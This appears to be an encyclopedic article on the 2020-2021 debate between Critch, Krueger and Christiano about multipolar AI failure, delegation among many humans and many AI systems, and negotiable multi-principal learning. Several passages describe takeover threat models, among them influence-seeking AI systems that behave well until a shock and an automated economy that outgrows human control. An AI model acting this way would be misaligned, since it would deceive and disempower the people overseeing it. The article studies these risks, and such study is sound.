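# Delegation among many humans and many AI systems, and the 2021 debate on multipolar failure

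## Background: alignment, delegation and a world of many powerful actors

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that act as people want. Much of its technical work has dealt with one person and one system. In 2020 and 2021 a small group of researchers debated, mostly on internet forums, the case in which many people and institutions delegate work to AI systems that trade, bargain and compete with one another. They asked whether humanity could still lose control of its future, or die out, even if every AI system tried to do what its own user wanted.

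In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of twenty-nine research directions, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that a catastrophe can result from the combined behaviour of many AI systems and many people, with no single system to blame. They concede that one could easily argue that an AI technology that caused human extinction must have failed to do what people wanted, since almost nobody wants extinction, but they think this argument can mislead. Paul Christiano, who became Critch's main critic, agreed that AI brings several kinds of danger. But he thought the particular catastrophes Critch went on to describe could only happen if the AI systems in them were failing their own users. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a system failing its user, which Christiano had already defined.

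### What "aligned" means

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with a person H if the system "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now call this property *intent alignment*. Christiano calls H the "operator", and Critch and Krueger use "stakeholder". The general term is *principal*, meaning the person or institution on whose behalf the system acts.

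Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help a person, H. Suppose the assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because it made the mistake while trying to give H what H wanted. On this view, alignment describes motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who learned everything about H would buy the right fruit more often without becoming any more aligned. An aligned system can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one.

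An aligned system also has to decide when to ask. It should weigh how much the choice between apples and oranges matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the interruption would be, and it can get this wrong too. A good part of the 2021 argument depended on whether an automated manager that was really trying to serve its principals would stop and check with them.

Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise". Nobody knows quite what "trying" means for a machine. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever objective its training rewarded, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success and most humans are not trying to maximise it. He considers "what H wants" even more of a problem. He still gave essentially the same definition of alignment in a December 2021 interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk.

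A system can be intent-aligned but incompetent. Even if it is competent, the outcome can be bad if what its principal wants is bad for other people. For example, a capable system that faithfully serves a fraudster will commit fraud. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, accounts for competence with a second term, *impact alignment*, which describes a system that succeeds in doing what its principal wants rather than only trying to.

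Neither term covers alignment with humanity as a whole. Critch and Krueger describe alignment as a relation between an AI system and some other entity, which might be a person, an institution or all of humanity, though they set aside the difficulty of defining alignment with all of humanity. A system aligned with a mining company need not be aligned with the people downstream of the mine. Critch suggests "civilizational alignment" as one possible name for the broader goal and keeps "alignment" for the narrow one. He cares most about what he calls *existential safety*, which means preventing AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction.

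Christiano made similar distinctions in a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*, dividing the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. Both men therefore believed that intent alignment would leave some problems unsolved. They disagreed about how much danger would remain once people achieved it, and about whether that danger included extinction through ordinary economic competition.

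### The alignment tax, and how many actors have to pay it

People may know how to build an aligned system and still not build it, because an unaligned one is cheaper or works better. This difference is called the *alignment tax*. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial explains that it includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment makes the system useless, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Most researchers expect something in between. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Christiano sees two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can become more willing to accept it, or researchers can find methods that reduce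 it.

A developer's willingness to go slowly for the sake of alignment depends a lot on its competition. A single dominant developer can take its time, but one of ten rivals may lose its customers if it does. Writers on AI futures call a world with one dominant power *unipolar*, and a world with several powerful actors, none of which controls the rest, *multipolar*.

They also argue about the speed of *take-off*, the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a take-off as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano has proposed a test based on economic growth, under which take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before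 it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent for the world economy in recent decades, so even a take-off that Christiano calls slow would feel very fast. A take-off lasting several years could be slow by his test and moderate by Bostrom's.

The two distinctions are independent, and Critch (2021) sets them out as a grid in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His stories are all multipolar. Some are slow and some are fast, but he asks readers not to dwell on that difference.

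### Four terms from game theory

Game theory has standard explanations for why several actors, each pursuing its own interests sensibly, can reach an outcome that none of them likes. A made-up example covers the ones that the debate needs. Two rival firms each have an AI system running their operations. Each firm can keep human review of the system's decisions, which is slow, or drop it. If only one firm drops review, it takes its rival's customers. If both drop it, neither gains on the other, and both suffer the accidents that review would have caught. Higher numbers mean that a firm does better.

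| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 5 |
| **Firm A drops review** | A: 5, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If Firm B keeps review, Firm A gets 5 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. So A does better to drop review whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both drop review and get 1 each.

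That outcome is the only *Nash equilibrium* in the table, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A game like this, in which each player's best move leads to a result that both like less than another available one, is called a *prisoner's dilemma*.

The *tragedy of the commons* is much the same problem with many players. Suppose 100 herders share a pasture. An extra cow is worth 1 unit to its owner and does 10 units of damage to the grass, shared equally among the herders. The owner bears only 0.1 units of the damage, for a net gain of 0.9. But if all 100 herders add a cow, each gains 1 unit and bears 10 units of damage. In general, if a cow is worth *g* to its owner and does damage *c* shared equally among *n* herders, each herder has a reason to add one whenever *g* is greater than *c*/*n*, but the group loses whenever *g* is less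 than *c*. As the number of herders grows, *c*/*n* falls, so more of the actions that harm the group benefit the herder who takes them.

The two firms could solve this by signing a contract that a court will enforce. Both would keep review, and they would have 6 between them, with a side payment if they want to split it unevenly. But if each insists on getting 4, they would need 8, so the talks collapse and they go back to 1 each. Either could have accepted 2 and been better off. This is a *bargaining failure*, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have made. Bargaining can also fail because the firms misjudge what the other would accept, or because they can't check that the other is keeping its word.

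All of this can happen without a misaligned AI system. Suppose each firm has an adviser that is perfectly intent-aligned with the firm's owners. If the advisers can only recommend a move in the table, both will recommend dropping review, so intent alignment would not prevent the bad result and might hasten it. But a capable adviser that cared about what its owners wanted would presumably also notice the outcome in which each firm gets 3 and start drafting a contract to secure it. Christiano made roughly this reply in a comment under Critch's 2020 post, pointing out that aligned AI systems could help people negotiate. Who is right depends on whether the necessary agreements would be available in time, which the table doesn't show.

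Critch and Krueger give an example closer to real AI development. Group A deploys a powerful system to manage machine-learning projects. The system lacks some key ability, so people can still stop it. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns of it and acquires the missing ability, after which nobody can stop the system. The groups have made no joint effort to keep the combined result safe for humans, and neither is solely responsible for it. Some members of each group may have foreseen the danger, but each group had an incentive to continue with its product.

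### "What failure looks like"

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) preceded the stories of 2021 and offered an alternative to the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. In the first half, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, but little better at pursuing the goals they really care about. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. Reformers fix some of these problems for a while, but the system grows too complex for human reasoning to correct, and people gradually lose their ability to steer society, with no clear moment at which it went wrong. In the second half, training happens to produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as that is the best way to gain influence. Then some shock, such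 as a war or a natural disaster, sets off a cascade of failures from which humans can't recover. Christiano presents both halves as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Critch's later stories also involve many automated institutions and no single villain, but Critch diagnoses the problem differently.

Carl Shulman, who also joined the 2021 discussion, complained in a comment under the essay that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into imagining a decline without violence. He wrote that in a world where every capable army is robotic, AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that humanity could not overcome. Readers can easily overlook this objection because these stories mostly describe gradual economic change and give the loss of military control only a sentence or two.

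### The participants and the dates

At the time of the debate, Andrew Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center in 2021. Vanessa Kosoy worked on the mathematical theory of alignment in association with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Shulman was a researcher associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

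In ARCHES, a 2020 paper that preceded the debate on multipolar failure, Andrew Critch and David Krueger sorted safety problems by how many humans delegate to how many AI systems. They doubted that solutions for one human and one system would be enough. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), is dated 30 May, but the paper's cover is dated 11 June.

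Critch's post on research areas followed on 19 November 2020. He scored each of ten existing fields out of ten for its helpfulness to existential safety, and said that about half his motive for writing was concern that alignment work on one human and one system was inadequate. Christiano and Kosoy both commented, and Christiano asked which risks would remain if firms, governments and markets continued to operate as they do now, with aligned AI systems working inside them. Critch replied the following spring that he put the largest share of his probability of existential catastrophe on causes other than individual systems having the wrong objectives for their users or creators.

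Critch's post on multipolar failure, written with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, appeared on 31 March 2021. It introduced the *production web*, a network of automated companies that eventually operates without humans. Christiano responded on 7 April with *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post, which he called "similar in many ways", reminded him to publish it. In both stories, automated industry booms, people grow richer while understanding less and less of what the machines are doing, and humans end up dead or powerless. Critch attributed this outcome to competitive pressure, while Christiano attributed it to machines that were never trying to do what people wanted.

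## Four kinds of delegation, and why one human with one AI system may not be enough

Critch and Krueger describe what people do with AI systems as *delegation*, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. There are four cases, each named for the number of people and then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person uses one system. In single/multi delegation, one person uses several systems. In multi/single delegation, several people share one system, and in multi/multi delegation, several people use several systems.

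They preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because alignment gets harder to define as the number of people and systems grows. It is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear when two people want incompatible things. With many systems, "aligned" could mean that each one serves its own principal, or that all of them together have an effect that people want. A group of systems could be aligned in one of these senses but not the other.

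Critch made the point more bluntly in a 2020 podcast interview, which the October 2020 essay *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length. Suppose many people use many AI systems, and some of the people get rich very fast while others get poor very fast. Critch said the systems are aligned for some of the people. He thought the debate over whether such systems are aligned was important, but that people didn't need to settle it before asking whether AI had led to human extinction.

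Talking about delegation also avoids treating an AI system as if it had a point of view and leaves humans accountable for whatever they delegate.

### One hospital, four cases

Suppose a hospital manager assigns an AI assistant to buy supplies. Critch and Krueger think that successful delegation depends on three human abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. If the manager can see that the assistant ranks suppliers by price alone, she can anticipate late deliveries. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, for example by typing that speed matters too. Developers also instruct a system through its code and training data. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. The manager might cut off the assistant's access to the hospital's bank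 account.

One could call pulling the plug an instruction that the laws of physics carry out. Critch and Krueger reply that it is at least a very special instruction, because it has to override all the others. Pulling the plug also becomes impractical once people depend on the system. No government could easily switch off a system that distributed the country's food, even if the switch worked.

Now suppose the manager has several assistants. One buys supplies, one runs the stockroom and one books operations. The purchasing and stockroom assistants both notice that masks are running low, and each places an order. Each has done its job, but the hospital ends up with twice the masks it needs. The manager could understand each assistant fully and still fail to predict what they would do together. The assistants might also cooperate too well. Critch and Krueger worry that a group of AI systems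 could turn out to be able to bargain collectively with governments or large companies, which nobody would have learned from testing the systems one at a time.

Shutting down a group is harder too. Critch and Krueger point out that one doctor can safely take a day off sick, but a hospital's doctors can't all do so at once. Stopping only some of the systems may be worse than stopping them all. If the booking assistant keeps running after the purchasing assistant has stopped, it will schedule operations for which there are no supplies.

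In the multi/single case, the hospital's board and the nurses' union share one scheduling system. The board wants to spend less on overtime, and the union wants longer rests between shifts. When the scheduler served only the manager, it could ask her for any information it lacked. Now, even with complete information about what both sides want, there may be no schedule that satisfies them. The board and the union also have to decide who can turn the system off. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems should shut down only if everyone in charge agrees, and others if any one party orders it. If the union can stop the scheduler alone, it has a powerful threat to use in pay talks. If the board has to agree, the union can't stop a schedule it considers dangerous.

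Finally, suppose two rival hospitals each have a purchasing agent when a drug runs short. One supplier has 100 doses left and will sell them as a single lot to the highest bidder. Each hospital has 50 patients who will die without the drug and 50 who would recover anyway, but more slowly. Each values a dose at 100 units if it saves a life and 40 if it speeds a recovery, so each agent will bid up to 50 × 100 + 50 × 40 = 7,000 units for the lot. The winning hospital pays about that much and gives half the doses to patients who would have recovered anyway, while 50 patients at the other hospital die. If the hospitals had bought the lot together and split it, every dose would have saved a life. The drug would have been worth 10,000 units to them together, and they could have bought it for far less because they would not have bid against each other.

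Both agents served their hospitals faithfully, but both hospitals would have preferred to split the lot, so this is a bargaining failure. A capable agent might well suggest splitting it. The other hospital would then have to trust that nobody would bid higher at the last minute, and competition law might forbid the deal. Critch and Krueger expect the same legal difficulty when rival AI companies try to share control of a system.

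They use the four cases and the three abilities to arrange their twenty-nine research directions, which they number in order:

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single/single** | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 | 12 |
| **Single/multi** | 13–16 | 17–20 | none | 8 |
| **Multi/single** | 21 | 22–24 | 25 | 5 |
| **Multi/multi** | 26 | 27 | 28–29 | 4 |

Direction 1 is about making AI systems easier to inspect, direction 6 about learning a person's preferences, and direction 9 about shutting systems down safely. Direction 16 would have AI systems report to one another and to humans as a company's staff do. Direction 21 is about keeping a committee's discussions of an AI system secret from that system, so that the members can safely talk about shutting it down. Direction 26 is about how much computing power and other resources a group must have before outsiders should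 inspect its work.

Multi/multi delegation has the fewest research directions, even though Critch and Krueger's main complaint is that researchers neglect it. This is partly because they list a direction that is useful in several cases only under the earliest of those cases, and partly because there was little existing work to build on. For single/multi control, they describe some problems and leave it to others to find research that would address them.

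In his November 2020 post on research areas, Critch added two more cases, zero/single and zero/multi, for research that doesn't need to involve a human. Making a system robust to unfamiliar conditions is zero/single, and training several systems by trial and error as they interact is zero/multi. He classified each field by the simplest situation to which it applies, so research labeled "zero" can still affect people. He expected companies to use the zero/multi work to run fleets of fast-moving machines, which might pose risks to human society.

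### What counts as one

The hospital counted as two principals when its board and its union shared a scheduler, but as one when its agent was bidding for drugs. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single human if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open how to tell when that is the case. The answer seems to depend on the task as well as the institution. The board and the union agree that the hospital needs drugs, so the purchasing agent can ignore the differences between them. It could not ignore those differences if the money came out of the nurses' pay. Similarly, if a company's shareholders, managers and staff want different things, a system described as "aligned with the company" may be aligned with only one of those groups.

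Systems are also hard to count. Critch and Krueger treat AI systems as separate if each has fast connections among its own sensors, processors and moving parts, but only slow connections to the others. They don't say how slow the connections have to be. By this test, a purchasing assistant that runs on forty tightly linked servers is one system, and three assistants that send each other occasional messages are three. Critch and Krueger resist treating the whole group as one agent because that would hide the work of dividing up tasks and deciding how much freedom each part should have.

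Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of the four cases. *John Maxwell's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, describes one that falls between multi/single and multi/multi, in which each person has their own agent and all the agents negotiate with one central server. Whether this is multi/single or multi/multi depends on whether one counts only the server or the personal agents too.

Critch and Krueger also use "AI system" much more loosely, to mean any collection of automated decision-makers, including ones built by competitors. An economy of automated companies can therefore count as thousands of systems when discussing who delegates to whom, and as one system when discussing whether humanity could stop it. The two counts are compatible, but readers can easily mistake a claim about a whole economy for a claim about a single machine.

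### Prepotent AI and human fragility

Critch and Krueger call AI technology *prepotent* if it meets two conditions. First, deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they wanted to. Steering the change in a different direction doesn't count as stopping it.

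AI can be prepotent without being more intelligent than humans in every way. It might be better at science and engineering than all the world's experts combined. It might copy itself and use up resources faster than people could respond, much as a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it. Or it might persuade governments to hand over their resources. AI can also become prepotent after people have started using it.

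Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI *misaligned* if humans could not survive its deployment, whereas Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do. If a network of AI systems killed everyone through its combined effects, Critch and Krueger would call it misaligned even if every system had faithfully served its user.

They mention, but set aside, the possibility that humanity might die out because it never used its power to save itself, even though it could have done so at any point. By their definition, the AI in this case is not misaligned, since people could have survived it. Critch's 2021 stories come close to this case, and much of the debate about them was over whether people would really fail to act.

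Critch and Krueger use the *human fragility argument* to explain why prepotent AI would be so dangerous. Humans need complicated food and the right amounts of oxygen, water, heat, pressure and radiation, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore be far worse for humans than for machines. Unless someone made an effort to keep it safe, prepotent AI would probably leave the Earth in a state that humans couldn't survive, just as a planet chosen at random would probably kill anyone who landed on it.

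Part of the argument is that many things could go wrong, even if each is unlikely. Suppose humans depend on 20 conditions and prepotent AI has a 5 per cent chance of ruining each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that it ruins at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But they might not be independent. AI that protected the air for the sake of humans would presumably protect the water too, and then the overall chance would be much closer to 5 per cent.

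The comparison with a random planet is also weaker than it looks, because people build AI systems for human customers, who want to stay alive, rather than at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people put into safety, and they don't claim to know how much would be enough. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex systems with tightly connected parts will eventually fail catastrophically. But they also cite research on organisations that have run dangerous systems for decades with very few serious failures, such as American air traffic control. They also ask why anyone would risk building prepotent AI when less powerful AI could be so useful. People might still end up with prepotent AI through many separate decisions.

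### From one system to many

Suppose researchers have solved the single/single problem, so that one person can rely on one powerful AI system. Critch and Krueger doubt that things would stay that simple for long, for four reasons:

- Outsiders would want to own the system or share control of it, because it could affect them so much.
- Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never been sure of success and so had never settled what to do next.
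- The creators could make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups would see what the system could do and try to build their own.

Outside pressure and quarrels among the creators increase the number of humans in control, while sales and imitation increase the number of systems. Critch and Krueger's overall claim, which they call the *multiplicity thesis*, is that soon after one human can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more humans to get involved and for more such systems to exist.

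Incentives may not have their usual effect if a government bans sales or a developer keeps its system secret. And if one system became overwhelmingly powerful before anyone could copy it, its owner might never have to deal with rivals. Conversely, Maxwell says that a single power is less likely to end up in charge of everything if such a sudden jump is implausible, and suggests that this may be why Critch chose his priorities.

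Large numbers of AI systems make safety harder even if the systems never interact. Critch considers a million uses of AI, any one of which could cause a disaster. If the failures are independent, people would have to be about 99.99994 per cent sure that each use is safe to be even 55 per cent sure that all of them are. If they were 99.9999 per cent sure of each, they could be only about 37 per cent sure of them all. This is a reason to do single/single research extremely well, rather than a problem with that research.

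The stronger reason to think single/single research isn't enough is that AI systems affect people other than their users. In an interview discussed in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch compared this to pollution. When someone drives to work, for example, most of the harm falls on other people. Economists call such harm an *externality*. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that broadcast the interview, reports that Critch considers externalities from many competing AI systems and their users the most likely source of existential risk.

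An AI system that is perfectly aligned with a driver will help the driver get to work, and might make driving so convenient that people drive more and pollute more. The essay's author had assumed that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe, and had never seen anyone raise this objection on the AI Alignment Forum, the main website for such discussions. People have passed many laws against pollution, though, and it hasn't killed everyone. The comparison shows that people can harm one another while each pursues reasonable goals, but not that they would let the harm continue until it killed everyone.

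### Would people coordinate without help?

Critch and Krueger describe three views about what would happen once many people had powerful AI systems that did what they wanted.

On the optimistic view, people would coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means, either to never build prepotent AI or to make sure it was safe. An optimist can accept the multiplicity thesis, but denies that researchers need to solve the technical problems of multi/multi delegation ahead of time. Critch and Krueger's main evidence for this view is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned CFCs. Scientists discovered in 1973 that these chemicals damage the ozone layer, and countries had signed the treaty by 1987. Critch and Krueger also mention the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards without a formal hierarchy.

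These are real successes, but relatively easy ones. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough that fourteen years was not too long, and fairly few companies made most of the CFCs. Internet standards are easier still, because a network that uses a different standard from everyone else mostly hurts itself. The hospitals in the drug shortage had a harder problem, because either could gain by breaking an agreement to share, and they had to reach one before the auction closed.

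Pessimists dispute the optimists' premise that ordinary institutions can keep up, because they think people would struggle to coordinate in time unless researchers had prepared technical solutions in advance. Critch and Krueger give the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. They attribute it to competing firms' trading algorithms. No firm wanted a crash, and it was over before people could work out what was happening.

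The market recovered, as an optimist could point out, with some help from the kind of safeguard a pessimist would want. An automatic mechanism that the exchange had built before the crash paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to steady soon afterwards. The flash crash is good evidence that interacting algorithms can do things none of their owners intended, and that preparation helps. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the damage was small and easy to reverse.

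Critch and Krueger also point to the First World War, in which armies used machine guns and mustard gas before their commanders had worked out how to fight a war with them. They note that these technologies had developed over the preceding century. If so, a lack of time does not fully explain the commanders' mistakes, and a slow take-off might not prevent similar mistakes with AI.

They add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than they do today. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. The fourteen years between the discovery about CFCs and the signing of the treaty would shrink to about five days, which would be fine if diplomats sped up as much as chemical companies did. A lot depends on whether people use AI to negotiate and regulate as quickly as they use it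 to produce things.

Critch and Krueger favour a third, precautionary view, that people don't need to know whether the optimist or the pessimist is right before they start to prepare. They acknowledge that this is a value judgement, not a prediction. They think it is wise to study the problems of multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable and needs the solutions, and they remark that pessimistic predictions are most useful when they lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Even a discouraging result could help, because if researchers found that they couldn't make the relationships between very powerful AI systems safe, they could advise people to build only one such system, or none.

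This is a strong case for doing some research on multi/multi delegation. But it doesn't show how large the danger is, so an optimist could accept all of it and still think a few researchers would be enough.

### Economic displacement

ARCHES had already listed the economic displacement of humans, the danger that Critch developed most fully in 2021, as "risk type 2b". Critch and Krueger class it as a social condition that makes the deployment of unsurvivable AI more likely. In their scenario, AI systems have replaced most people in the economy, so most people no longer have any power to bid for the survival of the human species.

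The scenario begins with idealistic people setting up autonomous corporations to make industries such as finance and manufacturing more efficient or more transparent. These corporations do better than human institutions and replace them. Other autonomous corporations go into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the rest. Eventually some group of corporations can buy everything it needs from its own members and keep growing without any human workers or customers.

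Until then, people could influence the corporations by refusing to work for them or buy from them. Afterwards, people would have nothing the corporations need, and Critch and Krueger think the machine economy as a whole could be prepotent. By the human fragility argument, its waste and its use of resources would endanger people by default. People would be safe only if the leading corporations coordinated to provide, or at least allow, something like welfare and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what humans could produce. No one in particular would have decided to create the machine economy, so no one would have been responsible for making it safe.

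Critch and Krueger illustrate the early stages with a small-business owner called Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in improving search rankings, so Alice pays one to design her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines. Eventually it writes all her posts. Alice never set out to replace herself as a writer, but each step made sense given what her competitors were doing.

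Critch and Krueger give three reasons why humans might lose this kind of competition to machines. Humans may be too slow, they may make worse decisions, and they can't open their minds for inspection, whereas a computer can record its internal workings. Machines might therefore prefer to deal with other machines, even when a human would do the job just as well. Critch and Krueger want researchers to look for roles in which nobody would gain much by replacing a human with an AI system. Their one example, which they admit is trivial, is a game that pays people for proving they are human.

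The scenario explains how people could lose their jobs and their bargaining power as workers and customers. It is less convincing about how they would lose everything else. A retired shareholder doesn't produce anything, but companies still pay her dividends because she owns part of them and the courts will enforce her rights. If people still owned the autonomous corporations, they could presumably order them to stop poisoning the air, and governments could tax the corporations or shut them down. For economic displacement to end in extinction, ownership and law would have to fail as well. That could happen if the AI systems stopped obeying their owners, or if owners and governments failed to intervene in time.

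## What changes with several humans or several AI systems

Christiano defined alignment for one principal and one system. Researchers have mostly used theorems to study what changes with more principals, and experiments to study what changes with more systems.

### Sharing a system with someone who has different beliefs

The simplest way to serve two people is to add up their interests. Suppose a number called a *utility* measures how good an outcome is for Alice, and another measures how good it is for Bob. The system gives each person's utility a weight, such as 0.5, and chooses the policy that makes the weighted total highest on average. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if Alice and Bob agree on how likely everything is, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a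 total with fixed weights. They could therefore bargain over the weights once and leave the rest to the system.

People rarely agree on how likely everything is, though. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that when two people assign different probabilities, fixed weights can be worse for both. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

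If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement before they see the cake. The arrangement is a bet on the colour, and a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, the robot gives her the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below 1/3, Bob always gets it, and if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits it. Critch checked that the ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3 don't help.

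In general, the system should multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal assigned to what the system has since observed. For example, the hospital board and the nurses' union that share a scheduling system start with equal weights. The board assigns a probability of 0.9 to a flu surge in January, and the union assigns 0.5. If the surge comes, the board's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the union's becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 0.70, gives the board about 64 per cent of the weight and the union about 36 per cent. If there is no surge, the figures are 0.05 and 0.25, and the union has about 83 per cent.

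The union would accept this because it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so it expects an average of 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 83, or about 60 per cent. The board, by its own beliefs, also expects about 60 per cent. Each thinks it is getting the better side of the bet, though they can't both be right.

The shifts add up, so if the board and the union each repeated its own forecast every winter, and a surge came ten winters in a row, the board would have more than 99 per cent of the weight. The arithmetic is the same as for updating beliefs on evidence, but here it changes whose interests the system serves as well as whose predictions it relies on. In the 2018 conference paper *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell proved a version of the same theorem and built a simple agent that settles bets in this way. Reinforcement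 learning means training a system by rewarding it for good results, and "negotiable" refers to the bargain over the weights.

After ten bad winters, it is unclear whether the scheduler is still aligned with the union. It is following the policy that the union agreed to, but the union now very much wants it to stop. The nurses still need as much rest as before, even though their union was bad at predicting flu. A system with one principal could notice such a change of mind and do what the principal now wants, but here that would break the union's agreement with the board. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, accept that agreements like this help only if the principals are still willing to uphold them after one of them has lost the bet.

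The theorem has other limits. It assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the union suspected that the board had hospital data the union hadn't seen, it should ask for the data rather than bet. Pareto-optimality is also a weak standard, as Critch acknowledges. A scheduler that ignored the union would meet it, since any improvement for the union would make the board worse off. The theorem describes how the weights should change, but the two sides still have to agree on the starting weights, and each will compare the deal with what it could get without one.

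Critch studied this mainly because failing to agree on a shared AI system might be very dangerous. Two countries that can't agree on how the system should behave may each build their own and race to make it more powerful, leaving less time to make it safe. If they disagree about what will happen, a system that settles bets between them appeals to both more than one that gives each country's goals a fixed weight, so they are more likely to share. Critch hoped that better methods for multi/single delegation would make a dangerous kind of multi/multi delegation less common.

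### Principals who misreport what they want

In practice, a system shared by several principals has to learn what each of them believes and wants, and they can gain by misleading it. The discussion so far has assumed that the system already has this information.

When an AI system serves one human, researchers often model how it learns what that person wants as an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it doesn't know at first, and learns them by watching. The human has every reason to teach it well. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) considered a robot that watches several humans and then tries to maximise their total utility. These humans have conflicting interests, because each wants the robot to favour their own preferences.

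Suppose Alice likes a room at 18 degrees and Bob likes it at 22. A robot watches each of them set the thermostat and then chooses the average. If both are honest, it chooses 20. But if Bob sets the thermostat to 26, the average is 22, exactly what he wants. In general, a person gets their way by multiplying their ideal by the number of people and subtracting everyone else's settings. If Alice expects Bob to choose 26, she should choose 2 × 18 − 26 = 10, but then Bob should choose 34, and the robot learns very little about what either of them likes.

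Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, derived essentially this formula for a common family of methods for learning from demonstrations. They showed that a computer can work out the best exaggeration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation wouldn't prevent it. The earlier paper includes an experiment with two humans in a small grid world. The second human did best by behaving honestly when their preferences were similar, but did better by taking a misleading route when their preferences were quite different.

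Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it much more extreme messages than people normally write. Tay was responding to what some people showed it, but it wasn't serving its creators or most of its users.

A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits how well any cleverer rule than averaging can work. Some rules give every person a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, so nobody has to think about manipulating the result. Any such rule must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose alone, or use a lottery to pick between rules of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues showed that the theorem applies to robots that learn from several people, as long as the people care much more about what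 the robot does later than about what happens while they are teaching it.

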